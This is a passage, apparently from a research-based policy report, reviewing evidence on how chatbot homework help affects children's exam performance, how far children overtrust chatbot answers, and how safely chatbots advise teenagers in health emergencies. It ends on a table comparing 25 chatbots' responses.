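Laws on companion chatbots mostly don't cover homework help. China's measures exempt study tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and California's two-hour daily limit would make little difference to a child who uses a chatbot to finish an hour's homework in twenty minutes. Yet schoolwork is one of children's most common uses of chatbots, and many parents and teachers worry that relying on chatbots weakens academic skills. There is now good evidence that teenagers who get answers from chatbots do worse on later exams, but much less evidence that they lose the ability to reason.

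Most research on AI in education cannot show whether homework help from chatbots weakens independent reasoning. Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI in schools, notes in *The 50 Percent Problem* that a Stanford review of more than 800 studies found only 20 whose methods could show cause and effect.

### Why effort builds knowledge

Cognitive offloading usually does no harm. Someone who adds up a bill on a calculator, for example, only wants the right total. But a teacher who sets thirty equations for homework doesn't need the answers and sets them to give students practice.

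Suppose a 13-year-old has to solve 3x + 7 = 22. To do it alone, she has to remember that she can subtract 7 from both sides, see that this leaves 3x = 15, and divide by 3. Recalling a method makes it easier to recall next time, and getting stuck shows her what she hasn't understood. If she pastes the equation into a chatbot and copies out x = 5, she hands in the same answer without any of this practice. If she instead asks for a hint, tries the next step and asks again, she still does most of the work. How a chatbot affects her learning should therefore depend heavily on what she asks it for.

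Psychologists had shown the value of such effort long before chatbots. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites research in which practice tests improved memory more than passive study did. In experiments from 2006, undergraduates who reread a passage remembered more of it five minutes later, but those who had tried to recall it remembered more after a week. Students are also poor judges of their own learning. In a 2019 study also cited in the paper, students took the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning less. A child may likewise believe that a chatbot's easy explanation taught her more than half an hour of struggle would have.

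### A trial with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of answers and hints from AI at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. In four 90-minute sessions, the students practised mathematics and then took a test without help. Some practised without AI, some with "GPT Base", which was GPT-4 with a ChatGPT-like interface, and some with "GPT Tutor", the same model instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

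Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on the later test. If the students without AI had averaged 60 marks on that test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so differences in ability or motivation are unlikely to explain the results. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

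GPT Tutor's hints largely removed the loss. Students who used the tutor scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI, yet KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the test than students who had practised alone. The practice scores would therefore have misled any teacher who used them to judge learning. Students who did worse after using AI also didn't notice that they had learned less.

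The trial took place in one school, and students were tested in the same session as they practised. It shows that easy access to answers can reduce how much students learn from a lesson, but not whether the loss lasts or grows.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu studied a much longer period, in which students chose their own tools. They obtained 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of all secondary students in a county in central China. The local education bureau supplied the students' scores on monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and its online platform recorded how long each assignment took.

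In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, after teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. Use had grown from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% of students, most of whom used Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

To estimate what happened when a student started using AI, the economists used a method called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example with two groups of students, one of which starts using a chatbot in October:

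| Group | Average score in September | Average score in March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts using a chatbot in October | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Never uses a chatbot | 68 | 71 | +3 |

The first group's scores fell by 10 points, while the second group's rose by 3 over the same months, perhaps because the March exam was easier. Without the chatbot, the first group should have gained about 3 points too, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is −10 − 3 = −13 points. The groups don't have to start from the same score, but this estimate assumes that their scores would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used a chatbot. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

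Researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved together before chatbot use began, though they can't observe what would have happened without chatbots. In the Chinese data, students who later used AI and students who never did had nearly identical scores for ten months before the users started. Strömberg and colleagues compared the groups separately for each starting month and averaged the results.

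After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had fallen 30%, from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores on the monthly exams had fallen 20%. Exam scores fell 5% among students who reported using AI for no more than an hour a week and 30% among those who reported using it for at least five hours. The declines were larger in grades 7 to 9 (24%) than in grades 10 to 12 (17%), and larger among students who had started near the top of the class than among those who had started near the bottom. They ranged from 9% in Chinese to an average of 27% in the social sciences.

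Entrance exam scores fell by about 7% on average across all AI users. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the university entrance exam. Many users had started only recently, and these exams cover several years of work, including material students learned before they had a chatbot. The evidence is weaker than for the monthly exams because each student takes an entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not check for parallel trends in the same way.

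### Very fast homework

Students who finished their homework suspiciously fast accounted for most of the loss. Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes per assignment, faster than even the quickest students without AI. These fast finishers got high homework marks, similar to what chatbots score on such questions, and very low exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues call this pattern "homework outsourcing".

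The 81% is a share of AI users, not of the lost marks, which the researchers do not break down. But AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, so the faster students must account for most of the lost marks.

Half of the students who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework in under 45 minutes, which the researchers count as full outsourcing. Riley applies this finding too broadly, taking it to mean that about half of all students had stopped doing their own homework. But Riley is right to reject the reading that AI raised exam scores for students who used it intelligently. The slower AI users only matched non-users. A few who spent at least 75 minutes appeared to do better, but Strömberg told Riley that there were only 20 of them, each in a single month.

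Lost homework time seems too small to explain a 20% fall in exam scores. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5% to 6% of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practising alone teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, that students who skip it learn less from the next lesson, and that many probably outsourced other schoolwork as well. These explanations are plausible, but other problems in the same months could also have contributed to the fall.

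### Students chose when to start

A child whose parents leave the county to find work may turn to a chatbot because nobody at home can help, and may get lower marks because the parents are gone. Difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the lower marks to the chatbot. Gabriel Demombynes raises this possibility in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, noting that many Chinese children live apart from parents who have migrated for work and that their schoolwork suffers.

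The matching scores before students started using AI can't rule this out, because the family trouble and the chatbot use would start at the same time. But if illness or family trouble often cut scores by 20% within six months, many students who weren't using AI should have had drops that large, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone in the county used it. Strömberg and colleagues found only five. So such shocks can't be the main explanation, though smaller ones could have exaggerated the loss. Demombynes thinks they probably played a very minor part, if any, but that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

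The estimated 20% fall in the monthly average equals 1.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread). If scores followed a bell curve, a fall that size would take a student from the middle of the group to below about nine in ten classmates. Averages over seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in one subject, so the effect in standard deviations is smaller within a single subject. In mathematics it is 0.84, which would take a student from the middle to below about eight in ten classmates. That is still far larger than most effects in education research. Other researchers need to repeat the study elsewhere before anyone applies its numbers to children in Ohio or Kent.

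The loss may also be shrinking. Five months after students started using AI, the loss was about 25% in early 2023 but about 16% by June 2025. Scores recovered similarly among students who had all started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI does not explain the smaller loss. Students or teachers may have learned to cope. But newer AI agents can complete whole assignments with even less effort from the student.

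### What PISA 2025 found

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. In 2025 it asked students for the first time how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. On average across member countries, 14% never or almost never did so, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, while about one in five used them almost every day. The links with science scores depended on what students used them for:

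- **Specific tasks:** students who did not use chatbots to summarise texts, do preliminary research or draft assignments generally outscored those who did.
- **General learning:** students who used a chatbot weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users once the OECD allowed for family background. Both daily users and occasional users scored lower.
- **Lessons in checking AI:** students who used AI at least weekly to learn, and whose teachers had set them to assess the quality of its output, scored slightly higher than non-users and occasional users.

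The last result is weak support for teaching children to use AI critically in schools, though it has encouraged that idea. Across all students, practice in assessing AI output had no link with science scores after the OECD accounted for family background. Richer students were also more likely to get such practice, so schools that want to offer it should start with poorer students.

None of these results can show whether chatbots raise or lower scores, because PISA tests each student only once. Chatbot users would score lower in a country where chatbots made students worse at science, but also in one where chatbots had no effect and struggling students used them more. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how well each student did before using a chatbot, which the Chinese exam records show.

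Adjusting for family background doesn't solve this problem. Non-users tended to come from poorer homes, which usually goes with lower scores, yet for specific tasks they did better than users. So wealth is unlikely to explain their advantage, but their earlier ability might. The OECD warns that the pattern may reflect who uses AI and how they use it.

### Supervised and unsupervised mathematics

Students may not admit how much they use AI, so Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for behavioural signs of it in ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics program. The publisher McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the five authors. The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require the student to move points or lines on a graph. This is another difference-in-differences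 comparison, but between kinds of problem rather than groups of students. If students had simply become better at mathematics, or more impatient, they should have sped up on both kinds.

Students sped up only on word problems. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, high school students cut the time they spent on word problems by 31% relative to graph problems. The drop was 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where children are about ten. This pattern fits the way children gain freedom to use chatbots unsupervised as they get older.

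To check whether AI was responsible, the researchers looked at a placement test that American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Students' time on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but didn't fall when it was supervised. If students had really become quicker, their times would have fallen under supervision too.

Rismanchian and colleagues also measured learning, but only among college students. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students used to get a question right, about 64% would now do so. The estimate is imprecise, and the fall in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is consistent with students getting the answers from AI. The study therefore shows a large change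 in high school students' study habits, but its evidence that such a change reduces learning comes from college students.

### Giving up sooner, and a result that points the other way

Two experiments on adults help explain why chatbots might harm learning in one setting and help in another. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited adults online to solve fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers, so they could get one by typing "answer?". After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

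In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these last problems and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped even weak participants in the AI group pass that test, so the groups were no longer equally able. A second experiment, with 585 participants, corrected this by testing everyone before the AI group got the assistant. The gap in correct answers was then smaller, at 71% compared with 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

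In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. They solved fewer of the final problems than those who had asked for hints (65% against 76%) and skipped more (13% against 5%), though both groups had done about equally well on the opening test. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted quick answers may have been less interested from the start.

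The session took about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same however many answers they got right. Skipping a fraction problem under those conditions is very different from a 14-year-old losing the habit of persevering with difficult work. Liu and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that AI reduces persistence in all tasks.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to an ordinary chatbot improved learning. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in half the rooms and forbade it in the rest. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week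 later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without help.

The way students used the chatbot probably explains much of this. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to class 61% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. Students in that 9% handed in better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later.

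The experiment also removed the main temptation to let the chatbot write the essay, because everyone had the same supervised study period and so had little to gain from finishing early. In the Chinese study, teenagers used AI to spend less time on homework, and those who kept spending the usual time lost little or nothing. The results are compatible, because a chatbot can help a motivated student learn more in an hour while leading a less motivated one to study for only twenty minutes. The Middlebury experiment shows that the harm isn't inevitable, but it is a poor guide to what unsupervised 13-year-olds will do, and Riley dismisses it as unlike real life.

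Some evidence on minors is also positive. The World Bank cites a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes describe the programme as after-school English classes in which teachers guided students' use of Microsoft's Copilot. Extra lessons with a teacher might have raised scores without AI, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gain.

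### Lower exam scores and weaker reasoning

Critics often speak of AI as damaging children's ability to think. Few researchers have measured that. The studies differ in whom they tested, what they tested without AI, and how long after students had used it:

| Study | Whom the researchers tested | What they tested | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | High school students | Mathematics they had just practised | Same session |
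| Strömberg and colleagues | Students in grades 7–12 | School subjects | Up to two years or more after first use |
| OECD | 15-year-olds | Science | Once, with no earlier score |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | College students | Mathematics | On a later placement test |
| Liu and colleagues | Adults | Fractions and reading, and willingness to keep trying | Within minutes |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Knowledge of one technical topic | Immediately and a week later |

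A girl who lets a chatbot do her geography homework may fail the exam because she never learned the material, yet still reason just as well about subjects she knows. But reasoning also depends on knowledge. Problems on the Chinese entrance exams may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use, and students can't reason through them without knowing both. Gaps in knowledge also accumulate, since a student who didn't learn fractions in March will struggle with equations in April. Such struggles could look like a decline in reasoning when they actually come from a lack of knowledge that good teaching could remedy.

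To detect a general loss of reasoning, researchers would have to test children on problems unrelated to the work they had handed over to chatbots, such as spotting the flaw in an argument about an unfamiliar subject. They would have to test them before and after months of chatbot use. Ideally, they would also randomly assign some schools to a chatbot that gives only hints. Following students who stop using chatbots for homework would also help, because a loss that disappears after a term of ordinary practice is much less serious than one that persists. None of the studies in the table did this.

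Brain studies don't show whether homework help from chatbots weakens independent reasoning. Strömberg and colleagues cite an MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less connectivity between brain regions as they wrote and had trouble recalling their own arguments. This suggests they thought less hard about the essay, but it doesn't show that they had become less able to think. The experiment was also small.

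### How schools have responded

Without waiting for such research, China's Ministry of Education released national guidance in May 2025 that sets different rules by age. Primary school pupils may not use open-ended generative AI on their own, though teachers can use it with them in class. Older students may explore how the tools work and use them for research, but may not copy AI-generated material into homework or exam answers. By June 2025, about 80% of secondary students in the county that Strömberg and colleagues studied were using generative AI, but these data come too soon after the guidance to show whether it works. According to Riley, Chinese AI companies also switch off their products during high-stakes exams, but this does not stop students from using them for the homework that prepares them for those exams.

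American policy has tightened more suddenly. On 2 September 2026 the New York City Mayor's Office announced, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), a one-year moratorium that covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total. It applies from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, with limited use in high schools. New York City Public Schools, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, warns families that generative AI can make it easier for students to "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, introduced a moratorium on student use at about the same time, as Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

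Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that New York's rules prohibit AI tutors and instructional programs as well as chatbots. Teachers may still use approved tools to plan lessons or translate materials, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or counsel students in a crisis. The city's March guidance had set no limits by grade.

The evidence supports only part of this policy. Younger secondary students in China lost more than older ones, which is a reason to be stricter in grades 7 and 8. There is little evidence of harm to learning in younger children, mainly because hardly anyone has studied it, and Rismanchian and colleagues found no change in how long American fifth-graders spent on mathematics. The Turkish trial doesn't support banning AI tutors along with chatbots, since the tutor that gave hints did no detectable harm. But that tutor didn't raise test scores either, so a school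 loses little by waiting a year for better evidence.

A bigger limitation is that schools can control chatbot use only in classrooms, while most of the measured harm comes from homework. A 12-year-old in Brooklyn can still paste her assignment into ChatGPT at home. Requiring companies to offer a tutoring mode might not change that. Strömberg and colleagues point out that free or cheap AI tutors already exist in China, and most students in their study preferred general chatbots that gave quick answers. A design duty would have to stop every popular chatbot from giving out homework answers, and chatbots often can't distinguish an equation in a child's homework from one in a parent's tax calculation.

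Strömberg and colleagues suggest giving more weight to closed-book exams taken in person, and telling students how much they may lose by outsourcing their work. They also advise parents and teachers to watch how long homework takes instead of relying on the marks. In their data, a teenager whose homework scores had suddenly risen while the work took a third less time was more likely to do badly on an exam than to do well.

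## Do children trust chatbots more than they should?

A child's trust in a chatbot is well placed if it matches how reliable the chatbot is on that question. A child can safely rely on a chatbot for the capital of Australia, but not for the birthday of a minor local author. Misplaced trust causes trouble when an answer is wrong, or when a child gives the chatbot a role it can't fill. Weakened learning is a separate problem, because a chatbot can cause it even when all its answers are right.

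Children can overtrust a chatbot by believing its false statements or by treating it as a friend with their interests at heart. A 15-year-old who knows her companion chatbot makes mistakes about history may still believe it cares about her. Research on robots also distinguishes these two kinds of trust. In *The Minds That Matter*, children judged a "Mind" robot intelligent and wanted to learn from it, and they judged a "Heart" robot kind.

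Surveys that ask whether children trust AI can't measure the first kind of overtrust. Suppose Amy and Ben each ask a chatbot ten questions, and it gets seven right:

| | Child accepts the answer | Child rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot is right** | Well-placed trust: Amy 7, Ben 4 | Undertrust: Amy 0, Ben 3 |
| **Chatbot is wrong** | Overtrust: Amy 0, Ben 3 | Well-placed doubt: Amy 3, Ben 0 |

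Amy and Ben both accepted seven answers out of ten, so both might say they mostly trust AI. But Amy judged every answer correctly, while Ben believed all three false ones. To detect this difference, researchers have to show children answers of known accuracy and compare how often they accept the right and wrong ones.

Children also disagree about what "trustworthy" means. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. Some of the younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots worked as intended. Older students associated trust more with openness about a chatbot's limits.

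### How young children choose whom to believe

Children can be selective about whom they believe. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes a standard test in which two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then give different names for an unfamiliar object, and preschoolers mostly accept the name given by the person who was right before.

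The children in this test can spot the unreliable person because they already know the names of the familiar objects. A child who asks a chatbot about something new can't check its answers this way, so she may catch few of its errors. Its good record on easy questions is also weak evidence that it will answer hard ones correctly.

Young children also expect machines to know things. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 143 children aged 4 to 6 whether they would take science questions to a voice assistant, such as Alexa, or to "a child like you". Most chose the assistant. An experimenter then read out an explanation from each, one of which was circular. For example, one explanation of how fish breathe underwater described their gills, while the other only repeated that fish breathe underwater and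 don't live on land.

On the first question, more children preferred the assistant's explanation, and the quality of the explanation made no detectable difference. In a second experiment with 167 children, they also preferred the assistant to a classroom teacher. Expecting a voice assistant to know more science than another 5-year-old is sensible, but accepting an empty explanation from it is closer to overtrust, especially since earlier studies found that children as young as four prefer real explanations to circular ones.

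Children's trust in machines changes with age, though not steadily. In *Shall I Trust You?*, children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9 played a trust game with a person or a robot. The 3-year-olds were quicker to trust the person, while the 7-year-olds generally trusted the robot more. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study by Hoehl and colleagues in which older children were less inclined to see machines as human-like but more inclined to believe the information machines gave them. So as children grow up, they may become less likely to treat a chatbot as a friend but more likely to believe its false statements.

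### Wrong and vague answers from ChatGPT

In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 American middle-school girls screenshots of ChatGPT's answers to five factual questions. Three answers were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls judged the wrong answers correct 59% of the time.

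Presentation mattered a great deal. The incorrect Google Docs instructions fooled 73% of the girls, some of whom trusted them because the steps were numbered. The wrong multiplication answer fooled 67% of one workshop group but only 36% of the other, where some girls noticed a problem, did the calculation themselves and prompted others to do the same. Chatbots now rarely get such calculations wrong, so children see fewer obvious errors that could make them watch for subtle ones.

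The girls could check the multiplication because they knew how to multiply. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children were more likely to overtrust AI on unfamiliar subjects, which are often where they need help. Children also approach chatbots differently. In nine focus groups with 24 middle-school students for *Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (2024), Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues found that some students set out to test ChatGPT, while others tried to socialise with it or explored subjects that interested them. Those who test it are presumably more likely to discover its errors.

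In *The Illusion of Understanding* (2025), Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues had 63 French students aged 14 and 15 explore six science problems with ChatGPT. The students accepted answers that experts considered vague or superficial nearly as often as good ones (71.4% versus 75.9%). Students who viewed AI more favourably or felt more confident about the subject were worse at telling the two apart.

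These figures probably overstate the problem. Students rated each answer on a three-point scale, and the researchers counted the middle rating, "general/incomplete", as acceptance, even though it fairly describes a vague answer. What the students did next is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, since only 14 of the 63 asked ChatGPT any follow-up question, and on average the students explained only about half of the problems well. Still, the study mainly measured how students dealt with vague answers, which are less dangerous than false ones.

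### Warm and plain replies

Even a chatbot that discusses only astronomy, shoes and dinosaurs can lead children to treat it as a person. In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), 63 students at an American school tried one in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their conversations already showed signs that the students were building a relationship with it.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how much a chatbot's conversational style affects such feelings. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Every participant read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project.

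In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot used the first person, expressed affection and promised support: "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the "transparent" one, it was polite but impersonal, and its first reply pointed out that AI "doesn't experience feelings". Both conversations were about the same length, and in both the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group. The adolescents then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

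| Rating by adolescents | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The largest difference was in emotional closeness. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their model. That conclusion is doubtful, since this difference (0.41 points) was larger than the significant difference in trust (0.31). A chatbot that avoids sounding like a friend may therefore seem less useful to adolescents.

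The effect on trust is also less certain than the effects on closeness and perceived humanness. Kim and colleagues report that the effects on closeness and humanness remained after accounting for adolescents' AI use and mental health diagnoses, but they don't report the same for trust. They measured trust with a single question, and neither conversation contained an obvious factual error. The experiment therefore shows that warmth makes a chatbot seem more trustworthy, but not that it makes adolescents believe more false statements.

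Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both styles equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their child, but 53% still preferred the relational style and 29% the transparent one. Many parents would therefore not welcome a law that made chatbots sound impersonal.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style tended to have worse family relationships than those who preferred the transparent style, scoring 46.6 against 51.9 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress. Their peer relationships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles equally. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

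These results fit the idea that a friendly chatbot appeals most to children who lack support elsewhere. But Kim and colleagues surveyed each family only once, so they can't tell whether poor relationships cause the preference. The adolescents also only read someone else's conversation, which is very different from confiding in a chatbot every night, so the study provides little evidence about long-term attachment.

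### Why teenagers can distrust AI and still believe it

About half of the American teenagers in Robb and Mann's 2025 survey distrusted information from AI companions. *Inside Middle Schoolers' Take on AI* (Klein, 2025) describes research from Texas Christian University which found that middle-school students are also well aware that AI gets facts wrong. A teenager can distrust AI in general and still believe a particular answer that looks right, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the experiments.

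*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a study of 116 French students in grades 8 and 9, supports this explanation. The researchers asked students about their attitudes to AI, including whether they considered ChatGPT's answers reliable, and then watched them use a chatbot to solve science problems. The questionnaire scores barely correlated with how well students did, and did not reliably predict whether they questioned weak responses. The questionnaire had not been validated for this age group, but the result is a good reason not to assume that children who say they distrust chatbots are protected.

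Surveys are more useful for comparing age groups. Robb and Mann found that 13- and 14-year-olds trusted AI companions' information more than older teenagers did. Kim and colleagues found that younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did. When Ozturk and colleagues let students choose how confident their chatbots sounded, those aged 10 to 13 chose more confidence than those aged 14 to 18, though the groups had only 24 and 15 students. The most trusting teenagers have therefore only just reached the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots.

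### Whether disclosures help

State companion chatbot laws require disclosure that the chatbot is AI, which corrects the belief that a person is typing. Disclosure may do little about emotional closeness, because the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment knew that both speakers were chatbots and still felt closer to the friendly one.

Saying that a chatbot has no feelings might do more. Kim and colleagues cite research by van Straten and colleagues in which children felt less close to a robot, and trusted it less, when it said it lacked human psychological capacities. Kim and colleagues' own experiment can't isolate the effect of such a statement, because the transparent chatbot also avoided affection, promises and the first person. The companies that Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) consulted for *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* wanted to know how often a chatbot should remind teenagers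 that it isn't a person. An experiment in which participants read a short conversation once can't answer that.

Neither kind of disclosure shows a child which answers are wrong, but a more specific warning might. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners adopted fewer incorrect answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. This would work best if the chatbot hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong, since children might learn to ignore a warning attached to every reply. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* and found that few such safeguards have been properly tested with young people.

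### Whether lessons about AI help

Lessons about AI can make students more suspicious of it without making them better at spotting its errors. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students, aged 18 and 19, to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and the other only introduced it. The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

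Overall, students accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations. Those who had read the fuller text accepted 49%, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. But they accepted only 63% of the right recommendations, compared with 81% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The fuller text thus seems to have replaced some overtrust with undertrust. The sample was small. Students also spent only about four minutes reading the text, so a longer course might work better.

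TRR 318, a German research centre, reports similar evidence from a study that was not specifically about children. In the study, urging people to be sceptical of an AI system's advice on classifying images did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Practice may work better than warnings. Clerc and colleagues gave some of the French students in their study a two-hour workshop in which they evaluated chatbot responses and improved weak prompts. Two days later, all the students worked on science problems that came with suggested prompts, some of which left out important information. After using one of these incomplete prompts, students who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group was also better at judging whether responses were correct, and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20,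 compared with 10.3).

These students accepted good prompts about as often as the others did, so they were not simply more suspicious. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability. The researchers also didn't test whether students checked facts elsewhere or whether the new habits lasted. PISA 2025 gave only weak support for teaching students to assess AI output.

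In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students also got better with practice at spotting AI agents that imitated them in a game, even as the imitations improved. They came to rely less on wording and more on social context. That skill could help protect them against impersonation, but it wouldn't help them judge whether a chatbot's answer is true.

The girls in Solyst and colleagues' workshop also became more critical of ChatGPT after learning which of its answers were wrong, and some questioned whether anyone should use it for medical advice. The researchers did not test whether the girls then judged new answers more accurately. A teacher could test this by giving students a new mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

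## How safe is the advice that chatbots give to minors?

A child who can't tell good advice from bad depends on getting good advice. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a true answer can still be unsafe for the child who asked:

- **It may assume an adult.** A weight-loss plan that suits a 40-year-old office worker may leave a growing 13-year-old short of food.
- **It may miss a warning sign.** A girl writes that she has barely slept all week, feels wonderful and wants to plan her revision. She may get a good timetable, although those symptoms together can indicate mania.
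- **It may leave the child alone with the problem.** A boy who is frightened of an adult relative may get a kind, sensible reply that never suggests telling a teacher or calling a helpline.

A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any of these answers, so to test advice properly, researchers also have to decide what the child needed.

### How many young people ask for advice

In February and March 2025, researchers from RAND, Harvard and other institutions surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% had asked generative AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous. That corresponds to about 5.4 million people, but many were adults, since the rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. The published figures imply a rate of about 8% for ages 12 to 17, or roughly 2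 million minors.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of repeating the survey in November 2025. The overall share had risen to 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. By the same calculation, about 16% of minors, or roughly 4 million, had asked for advice. Some of this apparent doubling may come from a change in the question, which now also mentioned feeling stressed, and some from chance, because both samples were small.

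Of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63% had told nobody and only 16% had told a trusted adult. A parent or doctor therefore seldom gets the chance to correct bad advice. The surveys covered only emotional problems, so they left out children who asked about diets, drugs, sex or a rash.

### Three emergencies, 25 chatbots

The most careful comparison of chatbots' advice to teenagers is *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 25 heavily used chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general-purpose. One researcher posed as an adolescent and used standard prompts to describe suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or substance use. The researcher presented each emergency once to each chatbot, which produced 75 conversations. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing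 which chatbot had produced them.

| Result | Companion (45 conversations) | General-purpose (30) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response was clinically appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 40.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| Response was empathetic | 42.2% | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Response was easy to understand | 71.1% | 96.7% | 81.3% |

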